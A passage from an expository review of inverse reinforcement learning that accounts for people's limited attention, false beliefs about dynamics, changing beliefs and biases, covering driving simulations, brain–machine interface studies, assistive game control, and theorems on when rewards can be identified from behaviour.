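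| λ_ice | Gain needed | Patch between cones (gain 4) | Patch beside parked car (gain 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Noticed | Noticed |
| −10 | 11 | Overlooked | Noticed |
| −100 | 101 | Overlooked | Overlooked |

The drivers that Banerjee and colleagues simulated with weights of −10 and −100 showed the same pattern.

The learner records the drive but not the construal, so it has to consider every construal the driver might have had:

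P(ζ | λ) = Σ_C P_λ(C | s₁) Π_t π_C(a_t | s_t)

For each construal, the method multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded actions under that construal's plan. It weights this product by the probability that a driver with bias λ would choose the construal, then adds up the weighted products. The estimate is the λ that gives the largest total.

The order of the two operations matters. Suppose a route has two patches of ice, and a driver is aware of ice on half of all drives. When aware, the driver crosses each patch with probability 0.05, and when unaware, with probability 0.95. Under the formula, the probability of crossing both patches on one drive is ½ × 0.95² + ½ × 0.05² = 0.45, and the probability of crossing the first and avoiding the second is 0.05. A model that averaged over construals separately at each patch would give both patterns a probability of 0.25. Summing over whole drives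 therefore makes it possible to distinguish a driver who sometimes forgets about ice from one who is indifferent to it.

It can do so only if the construal lasts for the whole drive. A driver who slips on the first patch may well notice the second. The formula treats this sequence as an unlikely error, although it may be a surprised driver's most natural response. Banerjee and colleagues leave construals that change during a drive to future work.

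### Recovering known biases

To test whether the method can work at all, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, drawing each driver's three weights at random between −50 and 50. Each driver completed 125 drives, five in each of 25 scenarios. The researchers then estimated the weights from the drives and compared the estimates with the true values. The estimates were accurate for ice and cones over a range of values, but much less accurate for parked cars.

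Their explanation is that the value of noticing a parked car outweighs the bias. Hitting a car directly ahead carries a penalty of about 200, so even a driver with a weight of −50 represents it, and behaves exactly like a driver with a weight of +50. The weight affects behaviour only where a parked car is a minor risk. This is a drawback for safety uses of the method, because biases about the most dangerous objects are the hardest to detect from behaviour. Under the theory, these biases also do the least harm, because the driver notices the danger anyway. But real drivers do hit parked cars, and if they overlook dangers for reasons that the theory omits, an estimate of λ may not reveal it.

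The comparison with IRL described in the first section used 100 drives by a driver with λ_ice = −10, λ_cone = 10 and λ_parked = 0. Banerjee and colleagues inspected the routes and also compared how probable the recorded drives were under five models. One had the true rewards and fitted only decision noise, three were increasingly flexible versions of IRL, and the last was attention-aware inverse planning. Even the most flexible version of IRL captured the data only to a limited extent.

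The fitted driver sometimes failed to reach the goal, probably because the original driver had a different plan for each construal, while one reward function gives a single plan with some noise around it. IRL can only imitate a mixture of plans by adding noise.

The comparison is limited by its design. Banerjee and colleagues looked for a scenario in which IRL would fail, to refute the idea that some sensible reward can always stand in for limited attention. They also allowed IRL only a narrow set of rewards. A separate bonus for each patch might have reproduced how often the driver crossed each one, though such a reward would be useless on any other road. The attention-aware model had an additional advantage because it had generated the data. How often IRL fails in this way on ordinary drives is unknown.

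### Real roads with simulated drivers

Planning separately for every construal is feasible on a small grid but not on a highway. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tested a method that needs less computation in GPUDrive, a driving simulator, on ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded real traffic. They hand-picked scenes in which the car had to interact closely with others, for example by yielding, changing lanes or merging onto a highway.

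They took a single driving policy, already trained by reinforcement learning, and hid vehicles from it instead of computing a new plan for each construal. The policy then drives as if the hidden vehicles did not exist. In one highway scene, the policy needed to pass a vehicle ahead. It drove round that vehicle in much the same way whether it received the whole scene or that vehicle alone. When it received only a vehicle behind, it headed straight for its destination and crashed.

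The researchers limited each construal to one vehicle to keep the number of construals small. A scene with 15 vehicles then has 15 construals instead of the 32,768 in the full theory. The ten scenes had 166 construals in total, and the researchers ran each one 40 times to estimate its value, which took an hour on one graphics processor. The restriction is severe, since merging usually requires attention to at least two vehicles, one in front of the gap and one behind it.

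The biases in this test concerned how vehicles move relative to the driver's car. One weight was for how far a vehicle lay from the direction the car was heading, another was for the difference between the two headings, and a third was for whether the vehicle was approaching or moving away. Banerjee and colleagues chose these because research on drivers has linked perceiving motion to the ability to spot hazards.

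The researchers simulated 215 drivers with different weights. For each driver, they drew eight construals in each of the ten scenes and recorded a nine-second drive with every construal, for a total of 80 drives, or 12 minutes. The method reliably recovered the weights from these recordings, taking about three and a half minutes per driver on a laptop. When the researchers varied the amount of data from 1.5 to 75 minutes, the error levelled off at around 12 minutes.

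The roads and the paths of the other vehicles came from recordings of real traffic. A trained policy drove the car whose attention the method was estimating, because Banerjee and colleagues needed the driver's actions and the dataset contains only the vehicles' states. These simulated drivers chose their construals by the same formula that the method used to interpret them, so twelve minutes is the amount of data needed when the model is exactly right. A human driver attends to several vehicles at once, changes focus from moment to moment, and may have habits that none of the three weights describes. The researchers call a test on human behaviour an important next step.

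### When neither the reward nor the bias is known

Rane and colleagues infer rewards but supply the construals by hand, while Banerjee and colleagues infer a tendency to form certain construals but supply the reward. A learner in the field usually has neither. Combining the two methods would give a likelihood of the form

P(ζ | R, λ) = Σ_C P(C | s₁; R, λ) Π_t π_{R,C}(a_t | s_t)

in which the reward appears twice. It determines what the driver does with a construal, and it also helps determine which construal the driver forms, because a driver who cares more about collisions has more reason to notice ice.

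The patch beside the parked car shows how much Banerjee and colleagues gained by knowing the reward. Let K be the driver's penalty for a collision. Noticing the ice is worth about 0.2 × K, so the driver overlooks it if 0.2 × K is less than 1 − λ_ice. A learner that knows K = 200 and sees the car go straight over the patch can infer that λ_ice is below about −39. A learner that doesn't know K can't tell this driver from one who worries much less about collisions and is less prone to ignoring ice, such as a driver with K = 40 and λ_ice = −10, who also drives straight on.

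More drives over similar patches would not distinguish them. The learner needs situations in which the driver has certainly noticed the parked car and must give up some reward to avoid it. If the car blocks the lane in plain view and the only way round it reduces the reward by 60 units, the driver with K = 200 takes the detour and the driver with K = 40 does not, whatever their weights for ice.

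## Inferring the dynamics a demonstrator believes in

A learner can infer how much a driver minds collisions from how they drive near a parked car in plain view, because there is little doubt about what the driver expects to happen. Conversely, if the learner knows what a person wants, it can use their actions to infer what they expect.

Suppose a person wants to move a cart 10 units along a track. They believe each unit of input moves the cart 2 units (a gain of 2), so they give an input of 5. The real gain is 3, and the cart stops at 15. A learner that assumes the person knows the real gain infers that they wanted to reach 15. A second learner, given the goal of 10, divides 10 by 5 and infers that the person believes the gain is 2. If the person later gives an input of 8 toward an unknown goal, the second learner infers a goal of 16, while the first infers 24.

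A learner that knows neither the goal nor the believed gain cannot determine either from the input. An input of 5 fits a goal of 10 with a gain of 2, a goal of 15 with a gain of 3, or any other goal that is five times the gain. More trips to unknown goals do not help, because each adds one input and one unknown goal.

### Known targets in brain–machine interfaces

An early method for estimating the gain a demonstrator believes in came from research on brain–machine interfaces, which turn recorded neural activity into the movement of a device such as a cursor. In *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, Golub, Chase and Yu (2013) estimated how a monkey expected its neural activity to move the cursor. They knew the monkey's goals, but the monkey saw the cursor after a delay and had to predict its current position. Their algorithm estimated these predictions, the delay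 and the monkey's internal model together. The internal model explained the neural signals significantly better than the real dynamics did.

Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, used the approach with two rhesus monkeys. The cursor followed the rule

x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t + b

where x_t is the cursor's position and velocity, and u_t is the recorded neural activity. The internal model has the same form, but with its own values for A, B and b. To estimate them, the researchers assumed that the monkey aims straight at the target from where it thinks the cursor is. If a pattern of neural activity consistently sends the cursor to the left of the target, the method infers that the monkey expects this pattern to send it straight ahead.

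The monkeys hit nearly every target, usually in less than a second, but the mismatch between their internal models and the real interface explained roughly 65% of their movement errors. A demonstrator can therefore be good at a task and still have false beliefs about it. The researchers measured this share on trials they had not used to fit the model, so most of the error was systematic. The evidence that a false belief caused it is weaker, because a consistent quirk in how the monkeys aimed could fit the same equations.

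The interface also made the problem unusually easy, because the researchers chose a linear rule for the cursor, recorded all the neural activity that moved it, and limited the relevant feedback to vision.

### Inverse soft Q-learning

Reddy and colleagues developed a method, inverse soft Q-learning, that does not require linear dynamics or a particular form of reward. It uses the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 and the soft value V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a), so Q satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

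Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T_H(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Standard IRL fixes the dynamics and searches for R. Inverse soft Q-learning starts from a known R and searches for T_H.

The data are demonstrations of several training tasks with known rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, such as steering to different targets. Each task i needs its own function Q_i because the rewards differ. All the tasks share one model of the internal dynamics, T_φ, because the person's beliefs about the controls should not depend on the target. For each task, the soft Bellman error measures how far Q_i is from what T_φ implies:

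δ_i(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − Σ_s′ T_φ(s′ | s, a) [R_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′)]

The method looks for the functions Q_i and the dynamics T_φ that make the recorded actions most likely, on the condition that δ_i is zero for every task, state and action. In the cart example, the recorded action requires Q to be highest at an input of 5. With a goal of 10, the condition allows this only if the believed gain is 2.

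Solving this problem exactly is difficult, so Reddy and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. They minimise

−Σ log π_i(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s, a)²

where the first sum runs over the recorded actions and the second over all tasks, states and actions. The constant ρ determines how much a violation of the Bellman equation counts. This lets the method adjust Q and T_φ together, without solving the whole planning problem again for every candidate T_φ. The drawback is that some violations may remain, so Q may fit an action that T_φ does not fully explain.

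If the states are continuous, the second sum becomes an integral that the method cannot compute. In that case, the method checks the equation only at states that random control inputs reach in the real environment, and T_φ predicts a single next state instead of a distribution.

### Why one training task is not enough

One known goal was enough for the cart because the person's belief consisted of a single number. On a grid of 7 by 7 cells with four actions, a full table of T_φ has 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604 entries. With only one training task, the table can fit almost any demonstrations. If the user presses "left" in some cell, the method can infer that they expect "left" to take them straight to the target from there, and it can do the same for every other cell. These dynamics would fit the demonstrations well but be useless for predicting what the user does when the target moves.

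Demonstrations of other tasks can rule out such explanations. If the user presses "left" in a cell to reach one target and "up" in the same cell to reach another, the dynamics must make "left" better than "up" for the first target and worse for the second.

Reddy and colleagues also propose a restriction on T_φ, which they call the action-intent prior:

T_φ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b T(s′ | s, b) f_φ(b | s, a)

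Here f_φ(b | s, a) is the probability that a user who takes action a in state s expects the effect that action b really has. Under this model, the user may think that "left" does what "down" does, but not that it jumps across the grid. This restriction reduces the table to 49 × 4 × 4 = 784 entries. It also excludes beliefs in effects that no real action has, such as a driver's belief that the brakes stop a car instantly.

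They tested both remedies on simulated users who had mixed up the four buttons, with 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. One user mixed them up the same way everywhere, and the other's confusion varied between parts of the grid. The estimates became more accurate with more training tasks, and were much better for the first user. The action-intent prior helped with the first user but had mixed effects with the second.

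Another test used continuous states. The simulated user steered a point with the arrow keys, believing that the keys set its velocity when they actually set its acceleration. So the point kept drifting after the user expected it to stop, and often circled the target or left the area. After demonstrations with 49 targets, the method correctly estimated that the user expected no inertia.

### From believed dynamics to rewards

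In a second stage, the learner can use T_φ, its estimate of T_H, to infer an unknown reward. It runs ordinary IRL but assumes that the demonstrator planned with T_φ instead of T. Reddy and colleagues tested this on the grid with the user who mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere. They trained a policy on each inferred reward and measured how much true reward it collected. Standard IRL failed to learn the rewards from this user, while the two-stage learner recovered them accurately. A third learner, which estimated the reward and the internal dynamics together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage learner.

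A user who has mixed up every button is an extreme case. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) varied how wrong the demonstrator's belief was. Its simulated demonstrators moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time but believed that this happened less often. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in this belief, faster in some environments than in others. The reward error was better predicted by how far the demonstrator's choices diverged from those of the model the learner assumed. An estimate of T_H therefore needs to be accurate mainly where a mistake would change the predicted behaviour. For example, the learner has little need to know what a driver believes about the surface of a road the driver would never take.

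### Carrying out what the person expected

The estimated dynamics can also help a person directly. If the system knows that the person with the cart believes in a gain of 2, an input of 5 tells it that they expect to move 10 units. It can then send the cart an input of 10/3 and get them there. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer. When the person chooses a^h in state s, the system executes the action

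a = argmin_b D_KL(T_φ(· | s, a^h) ‖ T(· | s, b))

where D_KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. In words, it takes the real action whose outcome is closest to the outcome the person expected. The system does not need to know the person's reward, but it will also carry out a bad plan faithfully.

The researchers tested this with twelve people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in a balanced order. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a training task. Seven settings govern the game's physics, including engine power and game speed. The researchers drew 100 random combinations of these settings and estimated how well each matched what players seemed to expect. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, and people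 played as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

With assistance, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
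| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |

All the differences except the one in the second row were statistically significant. The system often replaced the players' actions, yet players felt that it carried out their intentions better.

This is good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence that the estimated beliefs were right. The assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and players' actions rose from 18 to 84 per minute. A slower spacecraft could help someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts too slowly. The study compared assisted play only with unassisted play, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from the lower speed and how much came from matching players' beliefs.

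The distinction matters for inferring rewards. If a player plans as if the game were slow, a learner should use the slow dynamics, even if the player would give the correct speed when asked. If the player's reactions are the problem, the slow dynamics may fit the recorded rounds but give wrong predictions when the player has more time. The study tested reward inference with this method only in simulations, not on people's play.

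### Limits of the two-stage method

The first stage needs tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm can in principle work without them, but that learning the correct dynamics then usually becomes too difficult. A robot's designer could provide such tasks by asking the user to do something specific, such as putting a cup on a particular mat. But the pendulum experiments suggest that the resulting estimate may not apply to other tasks.

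The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed during the demonstrations. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a robot but still finds it hard to control, though it is less reasonable for a beginner.

The models of internal dynamics were small, too. Reddy and colleagues say they had no more than seven parameters in continuous tasks, although they list eight for the moving point. Someone who shares a kitchen with a robot could easily be wrong about more things than a model this small can represent, and Reddy and colleagues say that larger models would need better ways to rule out wrong explanations.

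### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

If no task with a known reward is available, a learner has to estimate the reward and the beliefs at the same time. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out this problem with three unknowns: the reward R, the demonstrator's believed dynamics T_H and the real dynamics T. Apart from the starting state, the likelihood of a recorded trajectory is

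Π_t π(a_t | s_t; R, T_H) · T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The first factor describes the person's choices and the second describes what happened next. In their experiments, Herman and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator knew the real dynamics, so T_H and T were the same and both factors provided information about them. They simulated an agent crossing a satellite map, where a move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest. A demonstrator who mostly walks around the forest leaves few records of how movement works there, but the detours suggest that moving through it is unreliable. By using this information, the method estimated the dynamics more accurately than two methods that relied only on the recorded movements, and it needed fewer demonstrations.

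This inference can go wrong if the demonstrator has a false belief about the forest, because the detours then reflect that belief rather than the forest itself. A learner that lets T_H differ from T avoids this mistake, but the second factor no longer helps it, so it has to estimate both R and T_H from the demonstrator's choices alone, as with the cart when both the goal and the believed gain are unknown.

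*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how this ambiguity appears during training. The learner can make the demonstrator's actions more likely by raising the reward of the states those actions lead to, or by changing the believed dynamics so that the actions lead to better states. Unless the dynamics or the reward is restricted, the learner cannot distinguish a high reward from overly optimistic dynamics. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may care a great deal about the prize or may overestimate the chance of winning it.

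Sometimes a person's corrections can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the person with the cart sees it stop at 15 and tries to bring it back to 10. If they still believe the gain is 2, they give an input of −2.5. With goal g and believed gain k, the learner now has two equations:

g = 5k

g − 15 = −2.5k

The only solution is k = 2 and g = 10. Here the learner doesn't need to know the goal, but it has to assume that the goal and the belief stayed the same for both inputs, that the person calculates exactly, and that one number describes the belief. When choices are noisy and thousands of probabilities are unknown, many solutions may fit the data. The next section covers theorems on when this happens.

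### Ratings that reversed a preference

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, estimated rewards and beliefs together from people's ratings of a robot. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner avoids the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for leaving the room dirty, although it did the best it could.

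Their model supposes that the person imagines how a good robot would behave, given the person's reward and beliefs, and compares the real robot with that. If π is the imagined policy and the robot takes n steps, the expected rating is

rating = highest rating × [Π_t π(a_t | s_t)]^(1/n)

The second factor is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the robot's actions. If the highest rating is 5, a robot that takes three actions with probability 0.9 each gets a rating of 4.5. If the last action instead has probability 0.1, the rating falls to about 2.2.

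The method starts with a probability distribution over rewards and another over beliefs. It draws samples from both, calculates the ratings each sample predicts, and shifts the distributions towards samples that predict the real ratings well. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that many combinations of reward and belief may fit the same ratings. The form they choose for the distributions helps to favour one combination.

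They first tested the method on simulated users of a 7-by-7 grid. Some users believed that "up" and "down" were reversed, while others had mixed up all four directions. The table shows how far the estimated rewards and beliefs were from the users' actual rewards and beliefs, so smaller numbers are better.

| Method | Reward error, up and down reversed | Belief error, up and down reversed | Reward error, all directions mixed up | Belief error, all directions mixed up |
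|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| Joint estimation adapted from Herman and colleagues | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming true beliefs | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, assuming true beliefs | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

Allowing for false beliefs roughly halved the reward error. When up and down were reversed, the two methods that assumed the demonstrator's beliefs were true moved in the opposite direction from the true reward.

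Gong and Zhang then ran an online study in which a robot fetches coffee. In the rain it can use an umbrella to stay dry, but this may make it spill the coffee. One group of participants rated a humanoid robot and another rated a wheeled one. The researchers recruited 20 people per group and kept 12 after removing those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. In the simulated task, the humanoid was less likely to spill the coffee while using an umbrella. Before seeing either robot act, however, participants expected the humanoid to be more likely to spill it (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale, p = 0.047). They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027).

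From the ratings, Gong and Zhang's method correctly inferred that people cared more about the humanoid getting wet. The version that assumed participants' beliefs were accurate inferred that they cared more about the wheeled robot. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose spilled coffee reduces reward by 10 units, and a participant approves of the humanoid using an umbrella even though they expect it to spill the coffee half the time. Letting the humanoid get wet must then reduce their reward by more than 5 units. A learner that uses the real chance of a spill, 10%, infers only that the reduction is more than 1 unit. For the wheeled robot, the participant expects a spill 10% of the time, but the real chance is 50%. The participant would approve of the umbrella if a wet robot reduced their reward by just over 1 unit, but the learner would infer a reduction of more than 5.

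The study shows that ignoring beliefs can reverse a comparison between two groups of real people, which fits the finding by Shaheen and colleagues that feedback reflects what people believe as well as what they want. But the study is small, the difference in beliefs was only just significant, and the researchers checked the inferred preferences against a single question that participants answered before giving their ratings.

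### Beliefs that change with practice

A person who watches the cart overshoot may revise their estimate of the gain from 2 to 3. They would then give an input of −1.67 to return to 10, and the cart would stop in the right place. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are fixed solves g = 5k and g − 15 = −1.67k, and gets a gain of 2.25 and a goal of 11.25. Both estimates are wrong because the person chose the two inputs under different beliefs about the gain.

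Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, estimate how beliefs change. They describe the person's current beliefs by a set of numbers θ_t, such as the believed gain, and write

θ_{t+1} = f(θ₀, x_{0:t+1}, u_{0:t})

where x and u are the states and actions so far. The function f describes how the person learns from experience. Tian and colleagues do not assume a particular form for it. They train a neural network to predict θ_t from the record, choosing the network that makes the person's actions most likely. Nobody has to tell the network what the person believed at any moment.

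Each new belief produces a new plan, so the learner would have to solve a planning problem for every step of every demonstration. To avoid this, Tian and colleagues assume linear dynamics, x′ = Ax + Bu, and a quadratic reward, −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, where x is the distance from the goal and Q and R are weights on distance and effort. The best action is then u = −Kx, and a standard equation gives K from A, B, Q and R. For a cart on a track, if effort is not penalized, K is 1 divided by the believed gain. The person in the example follows this rule when they divide the distance by 2.

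The researchers tested the method with two kinds of simulated learner. One adjusted its beliefs a little after every observation, and the other changed them only after a large surprise. In both cases, the network's estimates of the beliefs became more accurate as it got better at predicting actions.

A robot can use such a model to teach. Tian and colleagues rewarded their robot for reducing the difference between the person's beliefs and the real dynamics, and penalized it for altering the person's commands. They fitted the model of learning to data from 12 people and tested the robot with another 10. In the test, participants steered a real robot arm, which was biased in one direction, around four goals by pointing a finger at a webcam. The robot at first exaggerated its bias to make it easier to notice. Participants' commands were significantly closer to optimal when the robot taught them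 than when they practised alone (p = 0.001).

Participants did not report performing better or understanding the robot better. Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions, of about a minute each, were too short for people to notice a difference. They also measured the commands while the robot could still alter them, so the test does not show how well participants would have steered once it no longer could. Since nobody can observe a person's beliefs directly, better commands are only indirect evidence that those beliefs improved.

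The model has to attribute every change in behaviour to whatever θ represents. In the robot-arm study, θ represented the person's beliefs about the arm, and the researchers supplied the goals. In separate simulations, θ represented the person's goal, and the researchers assumed that the person knew how the arm worked. Suppose someone steers an object towards one tray, then switches to another. They may now prefer the second tray, or they may have noticed that the first was full. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that what they model as a change in reward could also be a change in subgoals under a fixed reward. They also warn that if a person has some other bias, such as short-sighted planning, the network will adjust its estimate of θ to compensate. A robot that acts on this estimate may then influence the person in unintended ways.

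## What behaviour alone can and cannot reveal about reward and representation

When a person switches trays, a learner may be unable to tell whether their preference or their beliefs have changed, however many movements it records. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that even a complete description of what a person would do in every situation does not rule out any reward function, unless the learner assumes something about how the person plans.

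### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner covers everything that determines how the person acts on the reward, including their representation φ_H, internal dynamics T_H and rationality coefficient β. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

Any policy is compatible with any reward, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. A learner that allows every planner therefore learns nothing about the reward from behaviour, and a system that acts on its guess takes a large risk. Suppose one of two roads is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, but the system doesn't know which is which. If it always takes the same road, it may lose 2 compared with the best choice. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average, and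 no other policy has a better worst case. In general, for every policy the system could follow, some reward makes the loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running p on R yields the policy, so a program for any compatible pair is nearly a program for π. In the other direction, a few extra instructions turn a program for π into one of these three pairs:

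- a person who wants nothing and follows π regardless
- a person who looks only at the next action and gets a reward of 1 for whatever π prescribes
- a person who gets a reward of −1 for whatever π prescribes and always picks the worst action

Each of these absurd pairs is therefore at most a small constant c longer than the simplest compatible pair. The complexities of the true pair (p, R) and its opposite (−p, −R) also differ by at most c, because two minus signs add little to the length of a description. The opposite pair describes a person who has the reverse of every preference and acts against those reversed preferences.

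How much this matters depends on c, which varies with the programming language. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a ten-bit difference makes one pair about 1,000 times more probable than the other, so pairs of similar complexity can have very different probabilities. The case against simplicity is strongest if the true pair is also much more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but only as a conjecture. They point out that a realistic account of a person's biases would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even one person's view changes between occasions. An account of someone's reward and biases therefore contains many choices that the behaviour does not determine.

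They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they presumably share some such assumptions.

### Four reasons to avoid a shortcut

No learner used in practice allows for a planner that always picks the worst action, but reasonable planners can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose a person can walk home by the main road, which takes nine steps with a reward of −1 each, or by a shortcut, which takes three. The first step of the shortcut is a steep flight of stairs with a reward of −4, and the other two have a reward of −1 each. The shortcut is safe and its total reward is 3 units higher, but the person takes the main road on 95% of days. With β = 1, the main road must seem 3 units better to the person. The table gives four explanations.

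| Explanation | Assumption | Main road compared with shortcut, as the person sees it | Probability of main road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the shortcut | It has an extra cost of 6 | −9 against −12 | 0.95 |
| Thinks it is dangerous | Expects a fall costing 60 with probability 0.1 | −9 against −12 | 0.95 |
| Does not notice it | Thinks of it on only 5% of days | −9 against −6 on those days | 0.95 |
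| Plans two steps ahead | Ignores all later costs | −2 against −5 | 0.95 |

Observing the same walk on more days would not help the learner choose between the four explanations. Yet a system that guides the person home should take the main road only if the first explanation is right. In the other three cases, the shortcut would be better by the person's own standards.

In the fourth explanation, unlike the others, the person may know about the shortcut and have no false beliefs about it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, added this kind of limit on foresight to adversarial IRL (AIRL). AIRL trains a reward to distinguish people's actions from those of a simulated policy, while the policy learns to earn that reward. They trained several policies on one shared reward, each adding up the reward over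 a different number of steps and using a learned estimate for the steps beyond. Another network set the weight of each policy in each situation, so the model could represent a person who looks further ahead on an empty road than near a car.

The researchers fitted the model to 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's action in episodes held back from training.

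| Model | Street crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One planning depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Mixture of depths, varying with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, with no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Letting the depth vary with the situation improved prediction in both tasks but hardly changed the inferred reward. The rewards from the new model and from standard AIRL had an average correlation of about 0.75 for street crossing and 0.86 for the highway, close to the correlations between repeated runs of the same method (0.80 to 0.85 and 0.83 to 0.88). Direct imitation predicted actions best without inferring any reward, so accurate prediction is poor evidence that an inferred reward is right.

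Kim and colleagues call the inferred planning depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by changing people's foresight directly, for instance by adding time pressure. Until someone does so, "plans fewer steps ahead" is one of several descriptions that fit the behaviour, as in the example of the person walking home.

### Which errors a behavioural model tolerates

A learner cannot avoid assuming some planner, and its assumption will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes are harmless. They call a function from rewards to policies a behavioural model. The learner assumes a model f, while the person actually follows g. If the person's true reward is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*) and settles on some reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). The assumed model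 f is robust to g if this always leads to an acceptable reward:

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies R₁ ≡ R₂

The definition also requires that f differ from g, that f can produce every policy g can produce, and that f leads to an acceptable reward when it is correct. The symbol ≡ can mean either that two rewards rank all policies in the same order or, less strictly, that they have the same optimal policies.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
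|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational, perfect choices afterwards | A wrong β | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often |
| Boltzmann-rational, equally random choices afterwards | A wrong value of the noise parameter | No simple description |

These results partly support the Boltzmann model. If a person makes many kinds of mistakes but still chooses the best action more often than any other in every state, a learner with unlimited data will find a reward with the right optimal policies. But it may misjudge how much worse the other actions are, which matters if the best one becomes unavailable. The person walking home does not meet this condition under the last three explanations, because they take the worse road on 95% of days. Systematic false beliefs and omissions often make a worse action the most frequent one, whereas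 occasional carelessness does not.

The model of a perfect demonstrator does badly partly because perfect choices carry little information. A person who always picks the better of two drinks chooses tea every time, whether tea is better by 0.1 or by 10. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks tea 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second. A learner that knows β can therefore infer how strong the preference is from how often the person picks the worse drink.

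Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, extended this point to systematic biases. They represented each bias as a change to the equation that defines an action's value, and simulated people who planned with the altered equations. When the learner had a correct model of the bias, it could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. But when it treated the bias as random noise, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The benefit therefore depends on having a correct model of how the person plans, which behaviour alone does not provide.

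### What a slightly wrong transition function can do

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three models in the table is robust if the learner is wrong about the transition function the demonstrator plans with. A learner makes this error whenever it assumes that a person with false beliefs about transitions plans with T.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives an example with three states. Suppose a person believes that an action leads to a good outcome with probability 0.90 and a bad one with probability 0.10, when the real probabilities are 0.91 and 0.09. Adding 100 to the reward of the good outcome and subtracting 900 from that of the bad one makes no difference on average under the person's beliefs, since 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 900 = 0, so the person behaves as before. Under the real probabilities, the change is worth 0.91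 × 100 − 0.09 × 900 = 10 on average each time the action is taken. Two people with these beliefs, one with the changed rewards and one without, therefore behave identically but would benefit from different actions. A learner that sees only their behaviour must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

The numbers 100 and 900 could be a thousand times larger, so the error has no upper limit. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. They prove that if the learner's transition function is wrong, however slightly, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which they regard as very large. The same applies to a wrong discount factor. For example, a reward of 900 for entering a state followed by −1,000 one step later has a discounted total of 0 at γ = 0.90,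 but −10 at γ = 0.91.

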